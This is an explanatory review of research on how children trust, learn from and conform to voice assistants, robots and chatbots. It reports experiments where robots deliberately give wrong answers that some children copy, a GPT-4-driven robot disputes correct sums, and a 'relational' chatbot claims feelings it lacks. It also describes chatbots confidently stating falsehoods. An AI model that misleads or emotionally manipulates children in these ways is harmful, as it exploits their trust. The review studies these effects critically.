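# Effects of conversational agents on children's behaviour, persuasion and information retention: a review of the evidence

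## What are conversational agents, and how are their effects measured?

Conversational agents are machines that converse with people in speech or text. They include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, talking robots, cartoon characters that ask the viewer questions, toys that answer back, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. AutoTutor, a program that tutors students by conversing in ordinary language, dates from the 1990s, before smart speakers. Since then, psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have run experiments on whether talking with such machines changes how people act, what they accept as true or worth buying, or how much they remember. Much of this work concerns children. Children who cannot yet read or type can use an agent by speaking to it, without help. Younger children also credit robots and voice agents with a richer mental life than older children do, according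 to earlier work reviewed by Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*.

### Kinds of agent

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a microphone that answers spoken requests, usually without a screen. A social robot has a body and can move, gesture or turn towards the child. An on-screen character is an animated figure in a video or app. An AI toy is a doll or stuffed animal with a microphone and a network connection inside. A chatbot exchanges typed messages, and increasingly speech, through a phone or computer.

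Researchers disagree about whether conversational agents include robots. Garg, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *The Last Decade of HCI Research on Children and Voice-based Conversational Agents*, define agents as systems capable of dialogue with users but exclude robots, because movement and gesture make it hard to isolate the effect of speech. Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, includes assistants, chatbots and social robots. The broader definition makes it easier to compare evidence, provided the comparison accounts for robots having bodies.

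### How an agent produces a reply

A voice agent is a chain of five programs. The first turns speech into text, the second identifies the speaker's meaning, the third tracks the conversation and chooses how to respond, the fourth puts the response into words, and the fifth turns those words into speech. Text chatbots don't need the first and last.

People write all of a scripted agent's replies in advance. Xu, He and colleagues describe one such agent in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*. They worked with the American public broadcaster PBS KIDS to make interactive episodes of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*, in which Elinor, the main character, stops about ten times per eleven-minute episode to ask the viewer a question. In one episode she tries various changes to a cardboard racing car and then asks how the car became faster. The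 child answers aloud, speech recognition transcribes the answer, and a second program assigns the text to one of a few categories, such as a change of shape, colour or engine. The researchers drew up these categories beforehand, partly from what children said in pilot sessions, and each has a prepared reply. A child who mentions the shape is told that this is right and hears an explanation of streamlining. A child who is wrong or unsure gets an easier question, which lists the options or recalls an earlier scene, and after a second miss Elinor explains the answer. If the child says nothing, she offers encouragement, and if the silence lasts she explains the answer and the story goes on.

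The program sorted the answers well. A researcher classified the same answers without knowing the program's choices, and the two agreed at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An agent built on a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far and the designers' instructions, rather than choosing from a list. The model can do this because it has been trained on large amounts of text. Kim and colleagues built such an agent, an animated on-screen red panda called Fluffo, to tell stories with five- and six-year-olds. A browser extension turned the child's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the next line, and a speech program read it out. The designers instructed the model to ask open questions and include the child's ideas in the story. A researcher also checked every line before Fluffo spoke it, a safeguard that is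 missing when a child uses a chatbot alone at home.

Designers can combine the two methods. Figueiredo gave a small OpenAI model a fixed plan for guiding a learner and compared it with the same model conversing freely, using 1,200 simulated exchanges that involved no children. With the plan, the model asked more questions, and more probing ones.

Any agent that a child speaks to has to recognise the words first, and speech recognition is less accurate for children's voices than for adults'. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The medium-sized version had an error rate of 39.1% for children aged four to seven, 13.5% for those aged eight to ten and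 15.2% for those aged eleven to fifteen. The error rate also depends on the surroundings. Among the recordings surveyed in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), it was 18% for three- to five-year-olds in a preschool, while for children at home it ranged from 21% to 111% and was highest for the youngest. The rate can exceed 100% because the program may insert words that nobody said. Young children also pause in mid-sentence, and voice agents often mistake the pause for the end and reply too soon. These problems probably affect Elinor less, because the program needs only enough words to choose among a few categories. Its accuracy did not vary significantly with the child's age.

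### Why findings do not carry over automatically

A trial of one kind of agent is weak evidence about the effects of another. In the studies that Figueiredo reviews, smart speakers encourage short exchanges about jokes and music, while phones and tablets support longer and more purposeful ones. Children also judge different types of machine differently. According to a Duke University summary, Teresa Flanagan and colleagues found that children aged four to eleven thought Alexa had more human-like thoughts and emotions than a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that does not converse.

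The difference between scripts and language models matters even more. Elinor, which is scripted, gives the same vetted reply to everyone who gives the same kind of answer, so a trial of Elinor tests a known treatment. A language model may tell two children different things, some of them false, and its behaviour changes when the company updates it. It can also sound more convincing. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, 2025) compared two versions of a simulated child for training helpline counsellors, one using only rules and the other adding a language model. The 37 participants tried both and found the version with the language model more believable. A more believable agent could plausibly have more influence, good or bad, but the experiment did not measure influence.

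### Behaviour, persuasion and retention

Researchers measure behaviour by observing and counting what people do. In one study that Garg and colleagues summarise, preschoolers asked more questions and solved more problems when they played with Spot, a question-answering agent, than when they played with a person.

Persuasion is a change in an attitude, belief or choice that a message was meant to bring about. To measure it, researchers need to know people's positions before and after the message, and to compare them with a group that didn't receive it. For example, children might rank five snacks, hear a robot recommend the one they ranked fourth, and then rank them again. If that snack rises further than the fourth-ranked snack does among children who heard the same robot talk about the weather, the recommendation had an effect.

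Retention is what a person still knows after a delay, tested without help. Many studies of learning do not measure it. Xu and colleagues gave their science test immediately after each episode. Some questions tested recall by asking children to repeat what the episode had taught, and others tested transfer by asking them to apply it to a new case. On 16 of the 23 questions, children who could not answer on their own were given three options and could still earn half the points. The test fairly measures what children learned from the cartoon that day, but a retention test would ask the questions again a week or a month later, without offering options.

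How much a child likes an agent and how long they talk to it are separate from these outcomes. Companies and researchers often report both because they are easy to collect, but a child can like a robot without learning anything from it. With Elinor, children who got replies fitted to their answers learned somewhat more than children who got the same reply whatever they said, yet first answers in both groups averaged 2.58 words. Measuring only the length of the children's answers would not have revealed the difference in learning. Kim and colleagues also found no association between how human-like a child thought Fluffo was and how many turns the two exchanged relative to the length of the session, though with 23 children the study could have detected only a strong link.

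When children who talk more also learn more, their prior knowledge may explain the link. In the interactive group, children who answered more of Elinor's questions scored higher on the test (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match). But across the whole sample, test scores were more closely correlated with prior science knowledge (0.76), and children who know more have more to say.

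### Trials and comparisons

Families that buy a smart speaker differ from families that do not, so we learn little about the speaker's effects by simply comparing their children. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning children to groups at random. Xu and colleagues recruited 275 children aged four to seven at a charter school in the western United States. Of the 246 who finished, 81 had been randomly assigned to watch the interactive episodes, 79 a pseudo-interactive version and 86 the ordinary broadcast. In groups of that size, differences in age, ability and temperament should roughly cancel out, and the team confirmed that the groups were similar at the start on the characteristics it recorded.

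What a trial can establish depends on what the comparison group does. The broadcast version told the same story without any questions, so the gap between it and the interactive version reflects the combined effect of questions and replies. In the pseudo-interactive version, Elinor asked the same questions, paused for a fixed time and gave a stock reply. The gap between this version and the interactive one isolates the effect of responsive feedback, meaning replies that depend on what the child has just said. It was half as large as the first gap. If the comparison group had watched nothing, any advantage could have come from the cartoon itself, so studies that compare an agent with no activity tend to overstate the agent's effect.

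Researchers can answer a more practical question, whether a machine can stand in for an adult, by comparing an agent with a human partner. In an earlier storybook experiment by Xu and others, children aged three to six understood the story better when either an agent or a person asked them questions about it. A finding of "no difference" between agent and adult needs careful interpretation, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

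Some researchers put every child through every condition. Kim and colleagues, for example, had each child tell stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and with both. This design prevents differences between children from distorting the comparison, but the order of the conditions can affect the results. The team varied whether children started with Fluffo or a parent, but the session with both always came last, when the children were more practised and perhaps more tired.

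Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, so that they cannot pick whichever analysis turns out best. Xu and colleagues preregistered their trial, and one of their results shows why the choice of analysis matters. They left out four children with very low scores, and the advantage of responsive feedback over stock replies then had a p-value of 0.046, just under the customary limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the condition made no difference.) With those children included, it was 0.06. The size of the effect barely changed, but a reader who looks only for "significant" results would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two analyses.

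In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls an agent that appears to act by itself. Researchers use this method to test an idea before the technology can deliver it. Xu and colleagues describe one such experiment with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, a cartoon in which Mickey asks questions, waits ten seconds and then praises the viewer whether or not the child has answered. Children answered 35% of his questions. When a concealed experimenter triggered the praise as soon as the child had finished speaking, they answered 73%. This is good evidence that timing matters to children, but it does not show how a product will perform, because the human operator never mishears an answer the way a speech recogniser does.

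### Reading an effect size

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert a gap between groups into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Take an invented trial in which children taught by an agent average 22 points and the comparison group averages 20, while individual scores have a standard deviation of 8. The effect is

(22 − 20) ÷ 8 = 0.25 SD.

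If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the agent group then does better than about 60% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the agent had no effect. If one child is chosen at random from each group, the child taught by the agent scores higher about 57% of the time. An effect of this size is worthwhile across a school system but very hard to notice in a single child. The effect size depends as much on the spread of scores as on the gap between the groups, so the same two-point gap on a test with a standard deviation of 4 would be 0.5 SD.

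Published effect sizes are usually adjusted. On the 45-point science test, the interactive group averaged 28.41 and the broadcast group 25.06. With a standard deviation of about 8.6, that is a difference of 0.39 SD. Xu and colleagues report 0.32 SD because they excluded the very low scorers and adjusted for differences in age, language and prior knowledge. They report a difference of 0.16 SD between the interactive and pseudo-interactive groups.

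### What researchers have studied

Trials like this one are a small part of the literature. Garg and colleagues searched the main outlets of human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines, for research on children and voice agents published between 2011 and 2020. They found 38 papers, of which 13 dealt with agents in the home and family, eight with learning, and five with children who have autism or communication difficulties. The rest covered storytelling, play, privacy and whether children see agents as human-like, and persuasion was not among the themes.

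Only 12 of the 38 papers were mainly quantitative, and seven of those were laboratory experiments. The other 26 relied on interviews, design sessions with families or prototype trials. In 13 papers, the agent was a mock-up operated by a person. Of the 24 papers that named a country, 17 came from the United States. Of all 38 papers, 27 included children aged six to 11, but only six included anyone aged 15 or over.

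Language models have changed conversational agents more than they have changed how researchers study them. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children and chatbots based on language models, published up to August 2025. Three were purely quantitative. Most lasted only one or a few sessions, and 28 used OpenAI's models. Such short studies are good for recording how children first talk to a chatbot, but poorly suited to finding out what they remember months later.

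### Two views of how people treat talking machines

Researchers disagree about whether people treat conversational agents as they treat one another. If they do, decades of research on teachers, friends and salesmen should predict the agents' effects; otherwise, researchers must test each effect anew.

Reeves and Nass (1996) took the first position, arguing that people's dealings with computers are "fundamentally social and natural". Their best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine rated it higher, at 5.6 against 4.5 on an index out of ten, much as people are gentler when they criticise someone face to face.

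Each group had ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 adults and found 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people extend social habits only to technology that is still new to them, but concedes that the students may also have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Either way, the theory is least likely to hold for a silent desktop. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will still hold for chatbots, which are newer and give off far more social signals. Evidence from robots is less supportive, since people in the experiments in *One size fits all?* did not show robots the consideration that they show other people.

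The rival view is specifically about children. In *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, Severson and Carlson (2010) discuss the proposal that children place robots in a new category of things "neither alive nor not alive". They cite a study in which children aged seven to fifteen met a robot dog. Only 21% called it alive, but 74% thought it could have feelings and 90% thought destroying it would be wrong. Severson and Carlson caution that children also attribute feelings to dolls while knowing that they are pretending, so the new category exists only if children mean what they say about robots.

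Later work with talking agents does not fully fit either view. Children who interacted with Fluffo, a panda, rated their parents as more human-like than Fluffo but still rated it fairly high on its ability to see, hear and know things. Jayathilake and Ma found that some children treated a chatbot as both a friend and a machine. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds told a voice assistant less than they told a person because they thought it did not care much about the direction of the conversation.

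## When do children believe what an agent tells them?

Young children cannot check most of what they hear. They rely on others to tell them the names of things, how germs spread and how far away the moon is, so they need some way to distinguish good sources from bad ones. Psychologists study this with the selective trust task, in which a child sees how accurate informants are and then chooses whom to ask or believe. Researchers first used the task to compare people, and now also use it with robots and voice assistants.

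### How the task works

In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) used a version with three phases. In the first, the child watches videos in which a human and a robot name familiar objects. An inaccurate informant might call a ball a shoe. The child already knows the right word, so they can tell who is wrong.

The second phase uses objects the child has never seen. Before either informant speaks, the experimenter asks the child which one they would like to ask for the object's name (an "ask" trial). The human and the robot then give different names, and the child says which is correct (an "endorse" trial). Since the child cannot know the real name, the choice has to rest on something about the informants, such as their record in the first phase or the fact that one of them is a machine. Children who chose at random would pick each informant half the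 time, so researchers look for departures from 50%.

The third phase tests which of the two the child likes more. The child says which one they would tell a secret to, have as a friend or prefer as a teacher, and which one is smarter.

### Accurate and inaccurate machines

Stower and colleagues recruited 118 children aged three to six, who took part online with a parent's help, and analysed data from 111. They randomly assigned each child to one of three pairs: an accurate human and an accurate robot, an accurate robot and an inaccurate human, or an accurate human and an inaccurate robot. When only one informant was accurate, children tended to ask that one and accept the names it gave, whether human or robot. When both were accurate, they chose the robot more often. Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that the preference for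 the robot was stronger among younger children, and that older children leaned increasingly towards the human, especially when the human had been accurate.

In the third phase, children were also more likely to choose the robot as a friend, a teacher and a keeper of secrets, especially when it had been the only accurate informant. Dolan reports that children in that condition tended to blame the human for mistakes, and takes this as a sign that they saw the robot as more competent. But the human had made the mistakes in that condition, so the children's answers may show only that they had paid attention. The children also saw videos rather than a robot in the room, and part of the robot's appeal may have been novelty. The study included no pair in which both informants were inaccurate, so we can't tell whether children would favour a robot in that case.

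In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were just over four years old on average, to six conditions, with about 30 children in each. Each child's informant was a voice assistant, a robot or a human, and was either accurate or inaccurate. The researchers first interviewed the children about how much agency the informant had, meaning roughly whether it could think and act for itself, and then gave them a selective trust task with new words.

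Three- and four-year-olds trusted the voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they trusted humans in general, even those who had just been wrong. The children's beliefs about agency explained some of the variation in their trust in voice assistants and humans, which suggests that they considered what kind of thing was talking as well as whether it was right.

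In both experiments, a machine's past accuracy affected whether young children believed it. Children in the Chinese study still trusted an inaccurate human, but those in the other study trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate human. The studies' designs may explain this difference. Stower and colleagues made children choose between a human and a robot, so a child who doubted the human had a better source to turn to. In the study by Geng and colleagues, each group of children dealt with only one kind of informant.

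Age is another possible reason. A researcher quoted in Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* suggests that younger children rely more on who an informant is, while older children rely more on how reliable the informant has been. That would explain why the Chinese preschoolers, who were mostly three or four, kept trusting humans who made mistakes. It fits the other experiment less well, because the youngest children in that experiment were the most drawn to the robot.

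### Asking and believing

A child can prefer to ask a machine without believing it more than a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged five and six choose whether to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, or from a person. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when it and the person then contradicted each other, they showed no preference for either answer. The sample is too small to prove that they trusted both equally, but the result shows why a wish to ask is a poor measure of belief. A child may choose a smart speaker because it is fun to talk to.

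In a larger study, *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 310 children. In the first, 143 children aged four to six chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you" on five topics, such as how fish breathe underwater and why it rains. Each child answered questions about the assistant they knew best, which for nearly half was Alexa. The children preferred the assistant on both measures, choosing to ask it the questions and favouring its explanations. In the second experiment, 167 children chose between an assistant and a classroom teacher, and again preferred the assistant.

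The first result is unsurprising, because a five-year-old has good reason to doubt that another five-year-old knows how aeroplanes fly. Children's preference for the assistant over a teacher is harder to explain this way. However, the method limits what we can conclude. In the first experiment, the experimenter read both explanations aloud over a video call and showed a photograph of the assistant, so the children never heard Alexa speak and were responding to its reputation. The endorse question was also an unusually weak test of belief, because children said whether they *liked* what the assistant or the child had said, and they could like an explanation without being sure it was true.

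The preference for machines seems to grow during the early school years. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise their own research and write that by age seven, children often prefer technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. This preference is reasonable for science facts. A device may also forecast the weather better than a teacher does, but it can't reliably predict the future in general, so preferring its predictions suggests that children trust it too much. Girouard and Gelman also found that children know little about how the devices work.

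### A parent or a chatbot

Many of these experiments compare a machine with a stranger. Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck instead compared ChatGPT with the child's own mother or father, in a preregistered study published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the procedure. The team tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in Uppsala, Sweden. Each child had an iPad running ChatGPT's voice mode and a smartphone connected to a parent in a nearby room. The researchers had given ChatGPT the child's name and interests. Before the test, the child chatted with it for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do.

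The child then chose whether to ask the parent or ChatGPT each of 21 questions, and only the chosen source replied. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word as a baby. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

The score for each type of question runs from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose ChatGPT. The figures in brackets convert the average score into the number of questions, out of seven, for which children chose ChatGPT.

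| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | +2.23 (4.6) | +2.09 (4.5) |
| Understanding other people | +2.74 (4.9) | +2.83 (4.9) |
| The child's own life | −2.60 (2.2) | −4.26 (1.4) |

As the researchers had predicted, children preferred ChatGPT for factual questions and their parents for questions about the children themselves. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." The preference for ChatGPT was moderate, and on average children still took more than two of the seven factual questions to a parent.

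The researchers made no prediction about questions on other people. Children might have thought that only a human could explain feelings, or they might have expected such questions to have correct answers that could be looked up. Children chose ChatGPT for these questions about as often as they did for facts, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy explains this result less well than the others, because why somebody is staring depends on who they are and what happened beforehand, and a parent is more likely to know that than a chatbot. However, the example question does not mention anyone in particular, so the parent's knowledge of the child's friends would have been little help in answering it.

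SmarterArticles reports that 82% of the children said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet 51% said ChatGPT knew the most, 23% said their parents did and 26% said both knew the same amount. Only one eight-year-old said a parent knew more. Older children were more aware of ChatGPT's errors but also trusted it more relative to their parents, which Astor and colleagues call a "developmental paradox". These beliefs are compatible, because a child can think that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong and that parents are wrong more often.

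The researchers list several limits. They used one AI system and a fairly homogeneous sample from one university city, and they tested the two age groups at different times, which makes the age comparison less reliable. Children had more time to get used to ChatGPT than to the arrangement with their parent, and ChatGPT's novelty may have attracted them. The researchers also did not ask children the reasons for their choices. The study is further limited as evidence about belief because only one source answered each question, so no child had to decide between a parent's answer and a conflicting one from ChatGPT.

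Children prefer people to machines on some subjects. In UROP Symposium's *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, children preferred to ask people rather than chatbots about their health. They recognised that a chatbot was fast and perhaps accurate, but said it could not have experiences or empathise. About a fifth of their reasons concerned their relationship with a person or how comfortable they felt with that person.

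### What makes an agent seem trustworthy

Designers can also change how much children trust an agent without making it more accurate. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a robot that asks for help. One hundred children aged six to ten in the Chicago area played a tablet game with Misty, a small autonomous robot that used a language model to produce its replies. The child and the robot took turns uncovering squares in search of gold, each on their own part of the screen. Four times during the game, the robot said either that its camera had stopped working or that it did not know which square to pick.

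The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of four conditions. After reporting a problem, the robot either asked the child for help or said that it would guess. It also spoke either neutrally or with emotion. In the emotional conditions, it told the child that it felt scared or stressed, and its eyes and voice changed to match.

Afterwards, an experimenter asked the children how honest and trustworthy the robot was, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). The robot that asked for help scored 2.72 and the one that guessed scored 2.43, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Emotional language had no significant effect on trust, but it mattered for how close children felt to the robot. Among children who met the emotional robot, those it asked for help rated their closeness to it at 2.56, compared with 2.06 for those it did not ask. With the neutral robot, asking made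 no significant difference to closeness.

Flanagan and colleagues suggest that admitting weakness makes a robot more trustworthy. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because both versions of the robot admitted the same weakness. One then asked the child for help, and the other guessed. The request gave the child something to do, and in the practice round the robot followed the child's suggestion. Children may have trusted this robot more because it listened to them, or because guessing made the other one look careless.

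After about 15 minutes with the robot, children's trust in it averaged 2.58 across all conditions, and their trust in a close friend averaged 2.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did feel closer to the friend. The similar trust ratings do not establish that children would believe the robot as readily as the friend, because the robot had taught them nothing and they had not had to decide whether to accept a fact from it.

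*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested a chatbot's wording in a preregistered online experiment with 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Every participant read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to them about it. The "relational" chatbot spoke like a friend. It said that it cared about the student and was proud of them, and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The "transparent" chatbot was also supportive, but it pointed out that AI has no feelings and talked about what many students experience.

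Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who did not want to talk to either and four who were unsure. Parents, who were choosing for their child, were more divided, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one.

On five-point scales, adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like and more likeable. The gap was large for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and smaller for trust (3.95 against 3.64). The trust result is also less secure, partly because it depends on a single item, rated from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". When the researchers repeated the analysis, allowing in turn for how much the adolescents used AI and whether they had a mental health diagnosis, they reported that the effects on human-likeness, liking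 and closeness held up, but did not list trust among them. There is also some doubt about how well such scales suit young people. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed a trust questionnaire with 289 children and found that scales designed for adults had limitations when used with them.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, by their parents' ratings, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. They scored 51.3 against 44.9 on an anxiety scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A single survey can't establish why. Young people who lack support elsewhere may find a warm chatbot more attractive, but anxious adolescents might also prefer warmth for other reasons.

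The participants in this experiment read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and said which style they liked, so the results measure preference and are weak evidence about influence. To measure influence, researchers would have to let adolescents talk to chatbots that gave the same advice in different styles, then see how many followed it. Some of the advice would have to be bad, because the concern is that adolescents will follow bad advice from a friendly chatbot.

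### When the agent is wrong

The same difficulty affects most research on whom children choose to ask. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voice assistant answers 90% of science questions correctly and a parent answers 70% correctly. A child who always believes the assistant will hold more true beliefs than one who always believes the parent, so preferring the assistant is good judgement. But that child will also believe the assistant's wrong answers. To find out whether a child trusts the assistant too much, researchers need to know how often the child accepts its correct answers and how often the child accepts its incorrect ones. A child who accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones can mostly tell them apart, while a child who accepts 80% of both cannot, even if it was sensible to ask the assistant.

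Haber and colleagues came close to this comparison by varying the quality of the explanations. In their first experiment, half of the children heard proper explanations from the assistant and circular ones, which repeat the question in different words, from the other child. The remaining children heard the reverse. One proper explanation was that a light turns on because the circuit is complete and electricity flows to it. The circular version was that it turns on because someone has turned on the switch.

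On the first topic, children who sided with the assistant were about as likely to have heard a circular explanation from it as a proper one. The same was true of children who sided with the peer, so the result does not suggest blind faith in Alexa in particular. The children seem to have paid little attention to the quality of either explanation, even though earlier studies had found that four-year-olds prefer non-circular explanations. A child who accepts a circular explanation, such as that fish breathe underwater because they do not live on land, learns very little but is not misled.

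The experiments with inaccurate robots and voice assistants are a better test because the machine was wrong. Children noticed the errors and trusted the machine less. This is good evidence that young children do not believe everything a machine tells them, although some will repeat a robot's answer even when they can see that it is wrong. But the errors were unusually easy to detect, because the machine consistently misnamed everyday objects whose names the children knew.

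Chatbots based on language models rarely fail in this way. They are right about nearly everything a six-year-old could check, and when they make something up, it is more likely to be about a subject the child knows nothing about. They sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. A child who judges the chatbot by its record, as the children in these experiments did, will therefore have good reason to believe a false answer. One six-year-old in Uppsala said of ChatGPT that "everyone can make mistakes", but knowing this does not help a child work out which answers are wrong.

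A more realistic experiment would use an agent that is right most of the time and occasionally wrong about things the child only partly knows. One group would hear the agent, a second would hear the same statements from a person, and a third would not hear them at all. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a machine misleads children more easily than a person does, and the third would show how many children would have made the same mistakes anyway.

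## Do agents change what children and adults do?

A child who doubts a machine's answer may still repeat it. Psychologists call this conformity, which means giving the same answer as others even when it is plainly wrong. Much of the research on it follows experiments that Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch seated a student among people who were secretly working with him and asked everyone in turn which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On two-thirds of the trials, his helpers all named the same wrong line. The students repeated the wrong answer on 32% of those trials, although about a quarter of the students never did.

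### Three robots and a line

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced Asch's helpers with three Nao robots, 58 cm tall humanoids that the experimenter addressed by name. The robots sat around a table with the participant, facing a television screen. For each new set of lines, they looked at the screen, paused briefly and answered aloud one after another, and the participant always answered last, also aloud. The robots were right on six of the 18 trials and unanimously wrong on the other 12.

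The team ran the task with 60 adults at a university and 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. They randomly assigned 21 of the children to do the task alone and 22 to do it with the robots. Of the adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 did it with the robots, and 20 did it with three people who gave the wrong answers.

According to the University of Plymouth, children working alone chose the right line 87% of the time, compared with 75% for those sitting with the robots. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer. Each trial offered two wrong lines, so random errors would have matched only about half the time. Accuracy did not fall on trials where the robots were right, which suggests that the robots did more than distract the children.

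The 74% is easy to misread. Bower, reporting the experiment for Science News, wrote that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers, but the figure is a share of the children's errors. They made errors on about a quarter of the trials where the robots were wrong, so the share of those trials on which they repeated the robots' answer was

0.25 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19,

or about one in five. Even that overstates the robots' influence, because children working alone also made mistakes and would sometimes have picked the same wrong line. The 12-point gap in accuracy is a better guide. It amounts to one or two extra errors per child over 12 trials.

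Adults did much worse when three people gave wrong answers, and 83% of their errors in that condition matched the group's answer. They were about as accurate with the robots as they were alone. The contrast with the children is uncertain because Vollmer and colleagues analysed the two experiments separately and report no direct test of whether the robots influenced children more than adults. The explanations of the task also differed, since adults read that the study was about how humans and robots judge what they see, while children heard that it was an eye test.

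The experiment also doesn't show whether robots influence children more than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues left out a condition with other children because it is hard to get several children to play along convincingly. An earlier study managed this with three classmates as the majority. According to *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 85% of the three- to five-year-olds in that study conformed, and 42% of the six- to eight-year-olds. Classmates may therefore have a stronger effect than robots, but the two studies may have counted conformity differently.

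### Why the children went along

The children may have believed the robots, or they may have known the robots were wrong and gone along with them anyway. Vollmer and colleagues interpret the result as social pressure because they consider the right answer obvious. But children answering without any influence were wrong 13% of the time, so the answer was not always obvious to them. A child who can't decide between two lines has some reason to treat three identical answers as evidence.

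Researchers can separate belief from deference by letting children answer privately or by giving them a reason to answer correctly. Experiments with human majorities have done both. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes one in which four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in front of others than when they pointed in private. In another, children complied with a group of adults without changing their minds. They named the line that the adults had wrongly chosen, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

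Vollmer and colleagues did not collect private answers or run such a practical test. Their participants answered aloud while an adult wrote down their answers, so the most likely explanation is that deference caused most of the copying and uncertainty added to it on the harder trials.

The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots into the school, called them by name and treated them as fellow participants, rather than to the robots themselves. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it still counts as peer pressure, because robots usually belong to some person or organisation. That is reasonable for a robot in a classroom, but there is less reason to expect the same effect from a toy in a child's bedroom, with no adult vouching for it. In Bower's article, the psychologist Paul Harris also asked whether particular movements caused the effect.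 The robots sometimes turned to look at the child after answering, which may have mattered more than their blinking or finger movements.

### Later experiments with robots and language models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the line task with children and robots, or a version in which children hear wrong answers from several chatbots. There is more research on adults, but its results conflict. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one robot version of Asch's experiment that found no significant conformity and a different version that found it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the evidence on AI advisers without bodies as mixed. In one study, people did not consider an answer more reliable when several AIs agreed on it, apparently because they regarded the AIs as search tools.

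The closest later study with children is *Robot Tutors or Peers?* (Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues, 2026), which involved 54 pupils in the final year of two Tanzanian primary schools. Each pupil worked with a single Nao robot whose replies came from GPT-4. The robot acted either as a teacher or as a ten-year-old friend who was also learning mathematics. It helped with difficult problems from the national examination, which gave pupils a reason to think it competent. It also asked four questions with obvious answers, such as 8 + 2, and disputed whatever the pupil said. When a pupil correctly answered 10, it said the answer was 16 because two eights make 16.

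Pupils who thought the robot was smart often accepted its answer even when they recognised it as wrong, which looks more like deference than belief. Rutatola and colleagues point out that Tanzanian pupils often regard the teacher as always right and expect to obey. The experiment shows that a robot running on a language model can benefit from the authority that teachers already have. It did not include a human teacher who disputed the same sums, so it cannot show that a robot is more likely than a teacher to make pupils give up a correct answer.

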